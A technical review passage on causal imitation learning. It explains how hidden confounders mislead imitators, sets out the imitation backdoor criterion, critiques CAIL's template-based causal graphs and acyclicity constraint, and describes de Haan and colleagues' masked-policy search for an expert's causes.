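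Hidden confounders are a particular worry in medicine because physicians see more at the bedside than anyone writes down. Suppose that half of a hospital's patients are gravely ill and that one physician can recognise them by sight. She gives a drug to exactly those patients. This is always the right choice, because the gravely ill recover only with the drug and the others only without it. The records omit how the patients looked but include heart rate, which is high in 80% of the gravely ill and 20% of the others. In the records, 80% of patients with a high heart rate received the drug, compared with 20% of those with a normal one.

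A second physician can't recognise the gravely ill by sight, so he relies on the heart monitor. He gives the drug to 80% of patients with a high heart rate and 20% of the others, and his exceptions are unrelated to how ill the patients are. Heart rate therefore has an arrow to his decision, but it has none to hers. Because his records have the same percentages as hers, no analysis of heart rates and prescriptions can show which physician produced which records.

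An imitator that reproduces these percentages makes the right choice for 68% of patients. It performs as well as the second physician and far worse than the first, who is always right. Bareinboim and colleagues give a similar example in which a driver responds to the tail light of the car in front, but the drone filming the traffic doesn't record the light. The imitator can only accelerate at random, as often as the driver did, and receives half the driver's reward.

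A hidden variable can also conceal a real arrow. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example in which a driver accelerates if the front car's motion and its tail light, each coded as 0 or 1, have the same value. Whatever the front car is doing, the two values match half the time, so the driver accelerates half the time. A recording without the tail light therefore shows no relationship between the front car's motion and the driver's action. But if the motion changes while the tail light stays the same, the driver's action always changes.

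Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, attributes such gaps to imperfect logging and to knowledge that only the expert has, and proposes policies that use earlier steps to recover some of the missing information. In the braking example, the driver's previous action provides some information about the unseen pedestrian. This is also why an imitator is prone to rely on the light, so a policy that uses history has to separate the information about the hidden cause from the nuisance correlations that come with it.

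### When imitation is still possible

Zhang and colleagues ask when an imitator can match the expert's results despite hidden confounders. These confounders influence both the expert's action X and the outcome Y used to judge the expert's performance, such as a patient's recovery. The outcome doesn't have to be in the recordings.

Their criterion, the imitation backdoor criterion, starts from a causal diagram that includes the unrecorded variables. The first step is to delete every arrow that leaves X, so that any remaining connection between X and Y comes from the reasons for the action and not from its effects. A set Z of the imitator's inputs satisfies the criterion if it blocks every remaining path:

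(Y ⊥ X | Z) in the diagram without the arrows out of X.

The symbol ⊥ means that no open path connects the two variables. A path through a chain or a common cause closes when the middle variable is in Z. A path through a common effect starts closed and opens when the common effect is in Z. The inputs must not be effects of the action.

If such a set exists, the imitator can match the expert by choosing each action as often as the expert did in the same circumstances, π(x | z) = P(x | z). Otherwise, the diagram alone cannot guarantee a match. For the first physician, the path from drug to recovery runs through the severity of the illness, which the records don't contain, so no set of inputs blocks it. For the second physician, the path is drug ← heart rate ← illness → recovery, and heart rate blocks it. Plain behaviour cloning is justified in the simplest favourable case, where the imitator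 receives everything the expert responds to and no hidden confounder affects the action.

Extra inputs can make an imitator worse even if they are accurate. In a simulated highway test, Zhang and colleagues trained one imitator on the speed of the car in front and another on both that speed and the braking of a car to the left. The left car and the driver both responded to the same unrecorded tail light, and unrecorded weather affected both the left car's braking and the outcome. Because that braking was a common effect of the tail light and the weather, including it opened a path between the driver's action and the outcome. The first imitator's reward distribution almost exactly matched the expert's, at a distance of 0.0018, while the second's distance was 0.2937.

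Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, describe a similar problem for a simulated ant robot in a maze. The robot's compass reading depends on its orientation, which only the expert sees, and on an unrecorded wind. An imitator may learn to turn right whenever the compass points east, and then turn into walls when the wind changes. In their confounded mazes, imitators that used all the inputs almost never reached the goal. Behaviour cloning without the compass achieved 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze and 71.2% in a large one, where its small errors had longer to accumulate. The researchers built the confounders into these tasks and knew the causal diagram, so choosing the inputs was much easier than it would be with ordinary recordings.

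Demonstrations usually contain many actions in sequence, and earlier actions affect later states. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the criterion to this case by starting from the last action and working backwards. Bareinboim and colleagues check each action in a diagram where all later actions already follow the imitator's policy. Either the action must no longer influence the outcome, or its inputs must block every backdoor path to the outcome.

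The first requirement allows a later action to make up for an earlier one. Suppose a physician's first prescription affects recovery only because she consults it when choosing the second. If the imitator bases the second prescription on a blood test alone, mistakes in the first no longer affect recovery, so the imitator can succeed without access to her reasons for choosing the first drug.

### Successful imitation does not recover the graph

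The criterion requires a causal diagram to determine which inputs are acceptable, so it cannot be used to discover one. Someone trying to learn which arrows lead to the expert's action would have to answer part of that question before they could supply the diagram.

The approved inputs may also differ from the expert's causes. In the highway test, the successful imitator did not use the tail light, although it was a real cause of the driver's action. Bareinboim and colleagues sampled 10,000 random models for each of several diagrams, including one that shows the opposite case, where the imitator needs an input that the expert doesn't use directly. Imitators that used only the recorded variables with arrows to the expert's actions had an average performance gap of 0.20%, compared with 0.05% for those that used the approved inputs. These gaps are small and vary a great deal between models,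 so they are more useful as an illustration of the theory than as a measure of the practical danger.

An imitator may even perform as well as the expert without responding to anything. If the recordings include outcomes, the specific probabilities in them sometimes make imitation possible where the criterion fails. In one such example by Zhang and colleagues, the expert's action varies with two hidden factors and succeeds 82% of the time. A policy that always takes the same action succeeds equally often, and its graph has no arrows into the action. Equal performance is therefore weak evidence that an imitator's actions have the same causes as the expert's.

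### Conditions for reading the expert's arrows from demonstrations

A builder who wants to infer the arrows into the expert's actions from demonstrations alone should check that:

- The recordings contain every variable that the expert responds to. Any remaining variation in the expert's choices is unrelated to the recorded state.
- The measurements of those variables are accurate. Otherwise, a nuisance variable can add information by making up for the errors, as the light does for the camera.
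- Each state variable sometimes changes while the variables that the test holds fixed stay the same. If the test holds the past fixed, the present state must not follow exactly from it.
- Each state value comes from before the action it is supposed to explain. If the brake light comes on at once and the recorder stores it beside the braking that caused it, an effect will look like a possible cause.
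- The expert follows the same policy throughout, or the builder knows where it changes. Otherwise, the data mix different sets of arrows.
- The demonstrations are numerous and varied enough to include the informative cases, such as the moments when a pedestrian has just appeared and the light is still off.

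## Learning the graph and the policy together

Those conditions apply to a graph of the expert. A builder who wants a graph of the imitator can make the graph part of the policy, so that the policy sends information along the arrows whenever it acts. The builder then doesn't have to infer the arrows from recordings. CAIL does this with a single training procedure that adjusts both the imitator's actions and the arrows, and the builder reads the graph out of the finished network. Zhao and colleagues claim this design guarantees that the graph agrees with the policy's behaviour. Their equations support only a weaker claim, because information can also reach an action without following an arrow.

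### A policy that computes through a graph

CAIL models each time step with one equation:

s(t+1), a(t) = f₂(G(t) · f₁(s(t), a(t−1))).

Here s(t) is the list of state variables at time t, and a(t−1) is the list of actions taken one step earlier. G(t) is a square table with a row and a column for every state variable and every action. The entry in row j and column i is the weight of the arrow from j to i, and zero means no arrow. A neural network f₁ turns each variable into an internal representation, G(t) mixes these representations along the arrows, and a second neural network f₂ turns the result into the next state and the current action.

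Zhao and colleagues' sepsis data, taken from intensive-care records, have 8 symptoms and 14 drugs, so the table is 22 by 22, with 484 entries. Only 112 of these entries represent arrows from a symptom to a drug, the arrows that most directly explain a prescription.

### Choosing a template

A single table would be wrong if the causes of the policy's actions change over time, but there is too little data to learn a new table for every time step. Zhao and colleagues therefore assume that a trajectory passes through a few stages and that the causal graph is constant within each stage. CAIL learns M randomly initialized tables, called templates, with M set to 3 in the main experiments.

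At each step, a network called the history encoder compresses all the states so far, s(1) to s(t), into a vector z(t). A second network turns each template Gᵢ into a vector uᵢ. The weight of template i is

αᵢ(t) = exp(⟨z(t), uᵢ⟩ / T) / Σₖ exp(⟨z(t), uₖ⟩ / T),

and the graph for that step is the weighted sum G(t) = Σᵢ αᵢ(t) Gᵢ. The inner product ⟨z, u⟩ measures how well the history matches the template. T is the temperature, which Zhao and colleagues set to 0.1. A low temperature exaggerates small differences. If two templates have inner products of 0.50 and 0.28, their weights are 0.55 and 0.45 at a temperature of 1, but 0.90 and 0.10 at a temperature of 0.1. With a difference of 1 between the inner products, the better match would get more than 99.99% of the weight. CAIL therefore usually comes close to using one template, and mixes them when the match is unclear.

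Nothing so far makes the templates correspond to stages. Before training, Zhao and colleagues therefore sort all the time steps into M clusters by their states and past actions. They then add a loss that is small when each cluster uses its own template:

−Σₜ Σᵢ qᵢ(t) log αᵢ(t),

where qᵢ(t) is 1 if step t belongs to cluster i and 0 otherwise. Because uᵢ depends on the template's own arrows, this loss can change the arrows too. An arrow may gain or lose some weight because that makes its template easier to match to a cluster, whether or not it improves the prediction of actions.

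### From the graph to an action

Each node has a vector of numbers, called an embedding. A state variable's embedding is its current value multiplied by a learned set of weights. CAIL then updates all the embeddings in two rounds of message passing. In each round, every node i receives a message from every node j that has an arrow to it:

message from j to i = [hᵢ, hⱼ] · W_edge,

new hᵢ = σ([Σⱼ Gⱼᵢ · (message from j to i), hᵢ] · W_agg).

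The h's are embeddings, the square brackets join two vectors end to end, the W's are learned matrices, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Zhao and colleagues call this design edge-aware because a message depends on both its sender and its receiver. They avoided the standard graph convolutional network because it works best when connected nodes are alike, and this graph connects different kinds of nodes, such as a drug and a heart rate.

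With two rounds, information can travel along at most two arrows. If the graph contains the chain X → Y → Z → drug, no information from X reaches the drug along that chain, even though a reader would naturally conclude that X influences the drug.

Each action has its own output branch, a small network that shares its first two layers with the other branches. The branch takes as input the action's final embedding and a number indicating whether the policy took that action at the previous step.

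Suppose that training on the braking example has produced two templates. The first has an arrow from the camera's report to braking, O → B, with weight 0.8. The second has L → B, from the dashboard light, with weight 0.7. The camera now reports a pedestrian, the light is off, and the car was not braking one step ago. A prediction takes five steps:

1. The history encoder produces z(t), whose inner products with the two templates are, say, 0.50 and 0.28.
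2. The softmax formula turns these into weights of 0.9 and 0.1.
3. The weighted sum gives a graph with O → B at 0.72 and L → B at 0.07.
4. Two rounds of message passing carry the camera's report, and a much weaker message from the light, into the embedding for braking.
5. The braking branch combines that embedding with the previous action, "not braking", and outputs a probability of braking.

Arrows that leave an action are harder to interpret. The main equation gives a(t−1) to f₁, so an arrow from one drug to another should carry information about whether the patient received the first drug earlier. But in the detailed description, each action's starting embedding is a learned parameter initialized at zero, which would make it the same at every time step. If so, an action's node doesn't contain the previous action and can only pass on what it received from other nodes in the first round.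 Zhao and colleagues interpret arrows between antibiotics as effects of earlier prescriptions, which fits the main equation better than the detailed description. Starting each action's embedding from the action's previous value would give the arrows that meaning.

### What training rewards

CAIL's imitation loss combines the two procedures described at the start. Like GAIL, it rewards the policy for state-action pairs that a discriminator D mistakes for the expert's, and it adds a small bonus for varied actions. Like behaviour cloning, it also rewards the policy for giving a high probability to the expert's recorded actions:

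E[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH − E[P(a | s)].

The first average is over pairs that the policy produces, H is the entropy of its choices, and the last average is over the demonstrations.

Computing the first average requires running the policy. This is easy in a simulated maze, but researchers can't let an untested imitator prescribe antibiotics to patients. Zhao and colleagues do not explain how they produced the policy's trajectories for the hospital data, so anyone with only recorded data will have to work out how to produce them before using CAIL.

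The next-state loss measures how well a second predictor forecasts each state variable from its embedding and its current value. The sparsity penalty is the sum of the absolute weights of all the arrows in all the templates, known as an L1 penalty. The complete objective is

imitation loss + γ₁ · next-state loss + λ₁ · sparsity penalty + γ₂ · template loss,

subject to the condition that no template contains a loop.

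CAIL applies Granger's idea through the sparsity penalty. Each unit of weight adds λ₁ to the loss, so an arrow should remain only if it lowers the prediction error by at least that much. If λ₁ is too high, training removes useful arrows along with the useless ones.

The sparsity penalty applies to the arrows but not to W_edge, the matrix that forms the messages, so the network can partly avoid it by shrinking the arrows and enlarging W_edge. If every arrow became ten times weaker and every entry of W_edge ten times larger, the predictions would stay the same while the penalty fell by 90%. Training may not go far in this direction, since it starts from moderate values and makes small adjustments. Still, the size of an arrow has no fixed meaning by itself, so it is safer to compare arrows within one trained model than across models.

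### Detecting loops with a formula

Searching for a loop-free graph is hard because the number of possible graphs grows extremely fast. There are 25 directed acyclic graphs on three nodes and about 4 × 10¹⁸ on ten. Networks also learn by small adjustments to continuous numbers, whereas a graph either has a loop or doesn't. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, solved both problems with a formula that is zero when a weighted graph has no loops and positive otherwise. Their method, NOTEARS, can then reduce this number gradually, like any other loss. For a table G with d nodes, the formula is

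h(G) = tr(exp(G∘G)) − d.

G∘G is the table with every entry squared, which removes minus signs, so that positive and negative loops can't cancel out. The matrix exponential is the sum

exp(B) = I + B + B²/2! + B³/3! + …,

where I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries. In Bᵏ, the diagonal entry for a node is the total weight of all routes that leave the node and return to it in exactly k steps. Without loops there are no such routes, so only I contributes to the trace. Its contribution is d, and subtracting d leaves zero.

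Suppose two nodes point at each other with weight 0.5. Squaring the weights gives 0.25 in each direction. A two-step round trip has weight 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. One such trip starts at each node, and the series divides the weights of two-step routes by 2, so together they contribute 0.0625. Round trips of four or more steps add very little, so h is about 0.063.

The training procedure uses the slope of h to remove the loop. In this example, the slope is about 0.25 for each of the two weights, so reducing either one lowers h. Once one of them reaches zero, h and its slope are both zero, so the formula no longer reduces the other weight.

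*DAG-GNN* (2019), which extends NOTEARS to nonlinear neural networks, replaces the exponential with a polynomial, tr((I + αG∘G)ᵈ) − d, where α is a positive number chosen by the user. The polynomial is also zero exactly when there are no loops, and it is easier to compute in software that lacks a matrix exponential. Zhao and colleagues cite DAG-GNN for their constraint but use the exponential.

### Mixing templates can create a loop

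CAIL applies the formula to each template separately, but the policy uses a mixture of templates. Suppose one template contains only A → B and another only B → A, each with weight 1, so neither has a loop. An equal mixture has weight 0.5 in each direction, which is the case just calculated, with h ≈ 0.063. A 0.9/0.1 mixture still has a loop. Its squared weights are 0.81 and 0.01, so their product is 0.0081 and h is about 0.008.

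Zhao and colleagues list acyclicity as a guaranteed property of CAIL's graphs, but the guarantee covers only the templates, not the graph in use at a given step. A drawing that leaves out weak arrows would hide the loop in the 0.9/0.1 mixture but not in the equal one. *LOCAL* (2024), a method for time series, avoids the penalty by using learned priorities to decide which arrows the graph may contain. To prevent loops in a mixture this way, all the templates would have to share one order, because templates with separate priorities could rank the same nodes in opposite orders.

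### One training step

To enforce the condition, CAIL uses the augmented Lagrangian method, which turns a strict constraint into a penalty that grows during training. If R is the total amount of looping in the templates, the method adds

λ₂R + (c/2)R²

to the loss. The multiplier λ₂ and the penalty strength c start small, so that the network can learn useful arrows before the pressure against loops becomes strong.

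At the step where the camera reports a pedestrian, the driver might brake while the imitator gives braking a probability of 60%. The discriminator trains first, learning to rate the driver's state-action pairs above the imitator's. The imitator trains next. Its imitation loss falls if the probability of braking rises, so the training procedure works backwards through the braking branch and the two rounds of messages to find which weight changes would raise that probability. If a stronger O → B arrow would help, both templates change, but the first template's arrow receives nine times the direct adjustment of the second's because the first template supplies 90% of the graph.

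The other losses adjust the same weights at the same time. The next-state loss adjusts the arrows into O and L, the sparsity penalty pulls every arrow's weight towards zero, the template loss pulls this step's weights towards its cluster's template, and the loop penalty weakens arrows that form a loop.

After going through all the demonstrations, the procedure measures R, adds c × R to λ₂, and checks whether to multiply c by 10. The loss may then jump. *Causal Discovery of Radiation Response Mechanisms in Human Cells* (2026), which uses DAG-GNN, describes such spikes as expected, because a sudden increase in the penalty disturbs the learned graph.

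The penalty brings R close to zero but may not make it exactly zero. According to *Differentiable DAG Sampling* (2022), the procedure does not guarantee a loop-free result, so users have to delete weak arrows at the end to remove any remaining loops. Part of the difficulty is that the slope of h is zero at every loop-free graph, and *DAGs with No Fears* (2020) found that common versions of the conditions that normally justify multipliers fail for this problem. NOTEARS and DAG-GNN both end by deleting arrows below a threshold, which DAG-GNN sets at 0.3. CAIL's published algorithm has no such step, so anyone implementing it should add one and then check that no loops remain.

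A graph without loops can still be wrong. On a standard set of protein measurements, DAG-GNN predicted 18 arrows. Of these, 8 were among the 20 in the accepted network and 3 pointed the wrong way. Zheng and colleagues could rely on proofs that, for linear models, the best-fitting graph is the true one if there is enough data. Zhao and colleagues offer no such proof for CAIL, whose networks are nonlinear.

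### Two apparent misprints

Two details of CAIL's published training procedure are inconsistent with the methods it builds on. Anyone implementing it directly from the paper would encounter both.

Zhao and colleagues appear to subtract the number of nodes, d, twice. They define H(G) = tr(exp(G∘G)) − d, as in NOTEARS, but their Equation 3 sums H(Gᵢ) − d over the templates. For three loop-free templates with 22 nodes each, the sum is −66 instead of 0. Requiring it to be zero would force the templates to contain loops. With one template and two nodes, for example, the condition would hold if the nodes pointed at each other with weights of about 1.15. The second subtraction is probably a misprint, since they write in the accompanying text that a value of zero means no loops.

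The rule for raising the penalty c appears to be reversed in CAIL's Algorithm 1. DAG-GNN increases c tenfold if the amount of looping is still more than a quarter of its previous value. NOTEARS also requires a penalty strong enough to shrink the looping by a set proportion each round. Algorithm 1 instead increases c when the looping has fallen to a quarter or less of its previous value, so the penalty grows after good progress and stays the same when progress stops.

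Suppose that c starts at 0.0001 and the looping stays at 0.063. Under DAG-GNN's rule, c reaches 10 after five increases. Under the printed rule, c rises once to 0.001, because the algorithm starts with an infinite previous value, and then stays there. The multiplier λ₂ still grows, but only to about 0.06 after 1,000 passes through the data, the maximum number of passes in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. The printed rule would therefore penalize a persistent loop very little.

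The same algorithm, as written, also minimises Equation 13, which states the constraint separately, instead of Equation 14, which includes the penalty. These details don't show that the experiments were wrong, because the code may have been correct. Anyone implementing the method should subtract d once, minimise the version with the penalty, and use DAG-GNN's rule for c.

### Arrows that run forward in time

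CAIL may not need the acyclicity constraint at all. NOTEARS was designed for data without a time order, such as measurements of many proteins in each of thousands of cells. Acyclicity guarantees that there is an order in which to calculate the values, which there wouldn't be if protein A depended on protein B and B also depended on A in the same measurement.

CAIL's main equation takes the current state and the previous action as inputs and outputs the next state and the current action, so each arrow runs from something already known to something not yet determined. Even if the same table contains both L → B and B → L, the arrows form no loop once each time step has its own nodes, as in the earlier example of the brake and the light. *Bayesian Dynamic Causal Discovery*, by Tong, Atanackovic and colleagues, treats feedback in the same way, because the usual acyclicity assumption fails for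 feedback unless the graph takes account of time. CAIL's network can also calculate its answer when the graph has a loop, because message passing stops after two rounds.

Imposing the constraint on CAIL's tables rules out feedback between a state variable and an action, which is common wherever a policy controls something. For example, a physician gives more of a drug when blood pressure is low, and the drug raises blood pressure. One template cannot keep both arrows, because with weights w₁ and w₂ the measure h is approximately (w₁w₂)², so one of the weights has to go to zero. If the arrow from the drug to blood pressure is more useful for predicting the next state, training may delete the arrow from blood pressure to the drug, which represents the policy's reason for giving the drug and is what the graph was supposed to show. The result may depend on γ₁, the weight the builder happened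 to give the next-state loss.

The constraint also excludes arrows from a variable to its own later value, because h counts them as one-step loops. But an action's previous value is often very useful for predicting its next value. This may be why CAIL gives each branch the previous value of its own action directly, and each next-state predictor the current value of its own variable.

When every arrow runs forward in time, a builder can drop the acyclicity constraint and keep the sparsity penalty. The constraint is still useful for arrows between simultaneous events, such as two drug choices made together, whose order would otherwise be ambiguous.

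### Stages fixed before training

CAIL's assumption that reasons change in stages is plausible for a disease with recognisable phases. The clustering is harder to defend. It groups time steps whose states and past actions look alike, but similar situations may call for different reasoning. A driver might follow the same rule on sunny and rainy days, yet clustering could separate them because so many measurements differ. It could also put approaching a junction and leaving it in the same stage, although the driver watches for different things in each. The template loss then encourages the policy to keep to these groups.

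The builder also chooses M. In the simulated tests, Zhao and colleagues set it to 3, the true number of graphs. They also chose 3 for the hospital data, based on prior knowledge about degrees of severity. Most builders won't know the true number. If M is too small, one template must combine reasons from several stages, and if it is too large, each template has less data to learn from. Zhao and colleagues leave learning the stages, instead of clustering them beforehand, to future work.

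Methods for time series outside imitation learning have relaxed these assumptions. Balsells Rodas, Tu and Kjellström (2021), in *Causal Discovery from Conditionally Stationary Time Series*, let the causal relationships change with a state. They report recovering the relationships accurately in two simulated settings, including cases where the state was hidden. *Beyond Stationarity in Time Series* (2026) also aims to discover the periods with different causal structures along with the graph.

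Bi, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *UnCLe*, do without stages and templates. They train a network to predict every variable in a time series from the past of all the variables. They then shuffle the values of one variable, j, across time, and measure how much worse the network predicts another variable, i, at each moment:

strength of j → i at time t = max(0, error with j shuffled − error with j intact).

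This gives a separate graph for every time step, with no M to choose. The training loss has a sparsity penalty but no acyclicity constraint, so the graphs may contain feedback.

But each arrow at each step depends on very little evidence. The brake light in the original example is off at 90% of steps, so a random shuffle leaves its value unchanged at 82% of them. If a network used only the light's latest value, UnCLe would find no arrow at those steps, however much the network relied on the light. Averaging over many shuffles would help. Replacing negative differences with zero creates the opposite problem, because random changes in the error can then count only in favour of an arrow. CAIL's templates reduce this noise by combining evidence from many steps.

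UnCLe's graph also describes the network that UnCLe trained to predict the series. If the series contains an imitator's states and actions, that network may rely on different inputs than the imitator does to predict the actions. CAIL needs no second model because its graph is part of the policy.

### Influence without an arrow

CAIL's graph is part of the policy, but it is incomplete because the equations allow information to affect an action by two routes without an arrow to that action. Zhao and colleagues do not discuss these routes as limits on the explanation. The argument below is an inference from the published equations, not an experimental result.

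The previous action is one route around the graph. The branch for action k receives [hₖ(t), aₖ(t−1)], but only hₖ(t) comes from the graph, so the branch could copy aₖ(t−1) even if no arrow led to action k.

In the original braking example, copying the previous action agrees with the driver at 98% of steps, so CAIL could reach 98% without any arrows. An arrow from the light would add nothing, because the light shows the same information as the previous action, and the sparsity penalty would remove it. The penalty does not apply to the direct input. The camera still adds a little information, so the finished graph might contain only O → B. A reader would then conclude that the imitator brakes because the camera reports a pedestrian, when it might mostly be repeating its last action, a failure that a causal graph should reveal.

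The history encoder provides the other route. It receives every state variable at every step so far, and its output determines the mixture of templates:

s(1), …, s(t) → z(t) → α(t) → G(t) → a(t).

A variable can therefore change an action by changing which arrows are active. Suppose one template has the arrow O → B and the other has no arrows into B. The encoder chooses the first template when the brake light is on and the second when it is off. Leaving aside the direct input from the previous action, the imitator brakes under the first template if the camera reports a pedestrian, and never brakes under the second. Switching off the light therefore stops it from braking, even though neither template has an arrow from L to B.

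The clustering makes such a case fairly likely. The steps where the light is on, the camera output shows a pedestrian and the car was braking a moment ago are similar, so they will tend to form a cluster, and the template loss then trains the encoder to recognise that cluster. A nuisance variable can therefore become part of the definition of a stage, where it is harder to notice than it would be as an arrow in the graph.

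A missing arrow in a CAIL graph therefore means only that the variable sends no direct message to that action. To show that the variable has no influence, the builder would have to change its current and past values and let the choice of template change too. Holding the template fixed would hide any influence the variable has through that choice.

Design changes can fix some of this. If the builder drops the acyclicity constraint and starts each action's embedding from its previous value, the branch no longer needs a separate input. The graph then needs an arrow to show that an action depends on its own past, and that arrow is penalized like any other. For the history encoder, the builder can limit the inputs to a few named variables, such as measures of how ill a patient is, and draw arrows from them to a node labelled "stage". Setting M to 1 removes that route completely, but assumes that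 the policy's reasons never change.

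## Using interventions to find the expert's causes

CAIL's graph describes the imitator. To find out what the driver responds to, a builder needs situations in which the light or the pedestrian appears without the other, and recordings may contain very few. De Haan and colleagues create such situations. They train imitators that rely on different inputs, then compare them using either the expert's answers in new situations or the imitators' performance on the task.

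### One network for every candidate graph

The candidates are the 2ⁿ yes-or-no lists described earlier, with 1 for an arrow and 0 for none. Training a separate network for each is impossible unless n is small. De Haan and colleagues instead train a single network f that receives the list G as an extra input:

π_G(x) = f([x ⊙ G, G]).

The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. Multiplying the state x by the list G sets every excluded variable to zero, so G acts as a mask. The network needs G as well as the masked state because a zero for the brake light, for example, could mean either that the light is off or that the mask hides it.

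During training, the procedure hides each variable independently with probability one half and adjusts the network to predict the expert's action from the rest. The network learns what the driver is likely to do given only the camera's output, only the light, both or neither. After training, choosing a mask, which specifies the variables to hide, gives the policy that uses only the remaining variables, without retraining.

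### Asking the expert

One way to choose a mask is to ask the expert about the states on which the masked policies disagree:

1. Let the masked policies act in the environment, with masks drawn at random, and record the states they reach.
2. Score each state by how much the policies disagree there: D(x) = E_G[KL(π_G(x), π_mix(x))]. Here π_mix is the average of all the masked policies, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.
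3. Ask the expert what to do in the states with the highest scores.
4. Draw a mask, measure how badly its policy predicts the expert's answers, and update the probability of each mask. Repeat this many times.
5. Return the most probable mask.

Only steps 1 and 3 require the environment or the expert. Suppose we are comparing two policies when a pedestrian is ahead and the light is off. The policy that takes the pedestrian as input gives braking a probability of 95%, and the one that takes the light as input gives it 5%. Their average is 50%, and each diverges from it by 0.71 bits. If both gave braking a probability of 95%, the score would be zero and the expert's answer would not help us choose between them.

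This procedure intervenes by letting the imitators act, without anyone setting the light by hand. The light then reflects their braking instead of the driver's, so situations with a pedestrian present and the light off become common.

Hidden confounders can make an expert's answers misleading if the builder shows her only the recorded variables. The physician described earlier recognises gravely ill patients by sight and ignores their heart rate. If she can't see the patient, she may have to judge by heart rate. Her answers would then support an arrow from heart rate to her action, even though heart rate doesn't affect what she does at the bedside.

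### Running the policies and comparing returns

The other way needs no further help from the expert. The builder draws a mask, runs its policy for a whole episode, records the return (the sum of the rewards), updates the probabilities, and repeats. De Haan and colleagues treat a mask's likelihood as proportional to the exponential of its return, reasoning that returns contain information about what a good expert would do. The builder needs only the total reward for each episode, not a reward for each step.

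Querying the expert and searching by returns can give different answers. For example, a driver might brake for pedestrians and also, from habit, whenever the radio plays the news. The driver's answers would reveal the arrow from the radio to braking, but a search based on returns would probably drop it, since braking for the news doesn't help with driving. Returns identify the inputs that help an imitator do the task, and these match the expert's causes only if all of the expert's causes are useful for the task.

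### Scoring masks without trying them all

With 30 variables there are more than a billion masks. De Haan and colleagues avoid scoring each one by assuming that every variable adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever the other variables are:

score(G) ≈ b + w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ.

This is the linear energy model. It has only n + 1 unknowns, which ordinary linear regression estimates from the masks tried so far. The probability that the next mask includes variable i is σ(wᵢ/τ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and the temperature τ controls how strongly the search favours variables with higher wᵢ.

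Take a car whose recordings contain three variables: whether a pedestrian is ahead (P), whether the car in front is close (C), and whether the dashboard brake light is on (L). The driver brakes for P and C. Suppose that four masks produce these invented returns:

| Mask (P, C, L) | What the policy sees | Return |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | Pedestrian | 60 |
| (0, 1, 0) | Car in front | 50 |
| (0, 0, 1) | Brake light | 10 |
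| (1, 1, 1) | All three | 60 |

For this set of masks, each weight is the average return with the variable minus the average return without it:

- w_P = (60 + 60)/2 − (50 + 10)/2 = 30
- w_C = (50 + 60)/2 − (60 + 10)/2 = 20
- w_L = (10 + 60)/2 − (60 + 50)/2 = −20

The constant b is 30. The best mask keeps the variables with positive weights, P and C, and its predicted return is 30 + 30 + 20 = 80, although the search has not tried it yet. At a temperature of 10, the next mask includes P with a probability of 95%, C with 88% and L with 12%. The search therefore draws the best mask, (1, 1, 0), about 74% of the time, so it soon tests the predicted return of 80.

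The assumption of fixed contributions can fail. Suppose the light adds 30 to the return when the policy can't see pedestrians and subtracts 10 when it can. Averaged over random masks, its weight is +10, so the model would keep it, even though the best policy leaves it out. The search partly corrects this because it increasingly draws masks that include pedestrians, where the light lowers the return.

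The published algorithm for the expert-query version fits the weights to each mask's prediction loss and then favours masks with high scores. Taken literally, this selects the policies that disagree most with the expert, so an implementation should use the negative of the loss in the regression.

### Why matching the expert forces the right graph

De Haan and colleagues' proof that matching the expert under interventions forces the right arrows, mentioned earlier, is short. It starts from a learner whose model gives the right answer for every setting of the state:

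p_learner(A | do(X = x)) = p_expert(A | do(X = x)) for all x.

When the state is set by intervention, it no longer depends on the previous state and action, so variable i can be related to the action only through its own arrow to the action. The same variables are related to the action in both models, so both models have the same arrows to the action.

The proof relies on three assumptions. First, both graphs must have the form used throughout the paper, in which the past influences the state variables and some of these influence the action. Second, the two models must agree on every setting, including ones that never occur in practice. Third, both models must be faithful, so that a variable with an arrow to the action is never independent of it. The driver in the earlier example, who accelerates when the front car's motion matches its tail light, violates the third assumption.

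The procedures only approximate these conditions, because the expert answers questions about a limited number of states, and a search based on returns includes no data on how the expert responds to interventions. The proof shows that interventions could identify the expert's causes in principle, but whether a few dozen are enough has to be tested experimentally.

### Results

De Haan and colleagues tested the search on their five benchmark tasks, with the previous action included in the state. In MountainCar and Hopper, where they compared returns, the search found the correct graph within tens of episodes, keeping the true causes and dropping the previous action. GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to do equally well on Hopper, and it produces no graph. They did not run GAIL on MountainCar because standard versions can't handle discrete actions.

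MountainCar is a weak test of search efficiency. Its three variables allow only eight masks, so 30 episodes are enough to try each at least three times. Hopper's 14 variables allow 16,384 masks, so success there is better evidence that the linear model works.

Expert queries also identified the correct graph in both tasks. DAgger, an older method that repeatedly asks the expert to label the states an imitator gets into, needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. The masked policies need fewer queries because the queries only have to distinguish between a limited set of candidate graphs.

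Hiding inputs at random during training, a standard technique called dropout, may already discourage a network from relying on any one input. Running the same network with nothing hidden separates this benefit from the benefit of choosing a mask. Run this way, the network did better than ordinary behaviour cloning on MountainCar and Hopper, but clearly worse than with the chosen mask.

Comparing returns improved play in all three Atari games, where an autoencoder supplied the variables. In Pong and UpNDown, the imitator performed as well as one that used the same kind of autoencoder but never saw the previous action. Querying the expert did not help in these games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for scoring points. This is plausible, since a single missed ball in Pong matters more than many harmless differences in movement.

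The researchers checked the Pong graph by eye. They encoded a frame, randomized all the variables that the search had rejected, and decoded the result into an image. The ball and paddles stayed where they were, while the digit showing the previous action changed or became unreadable. When they repeated this with a random graph that excluded the same number of variables, the ball and paddles changed a great deal. This supports the graph as a whole, though it doesn't test each arrow.

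### What the selected mask explains

As an explanation, the mask lists the inputs that matter. Its zeros are more informative than the missing arrows in a CAIL graph because the network never receives a masked variable, so that variable cannot affect the action by another route. However, an unmasked variable may carry the same information. For example, if a builder masks the brake light but keeps a record of the previous braking, the imitator can still copy its own previous braking.

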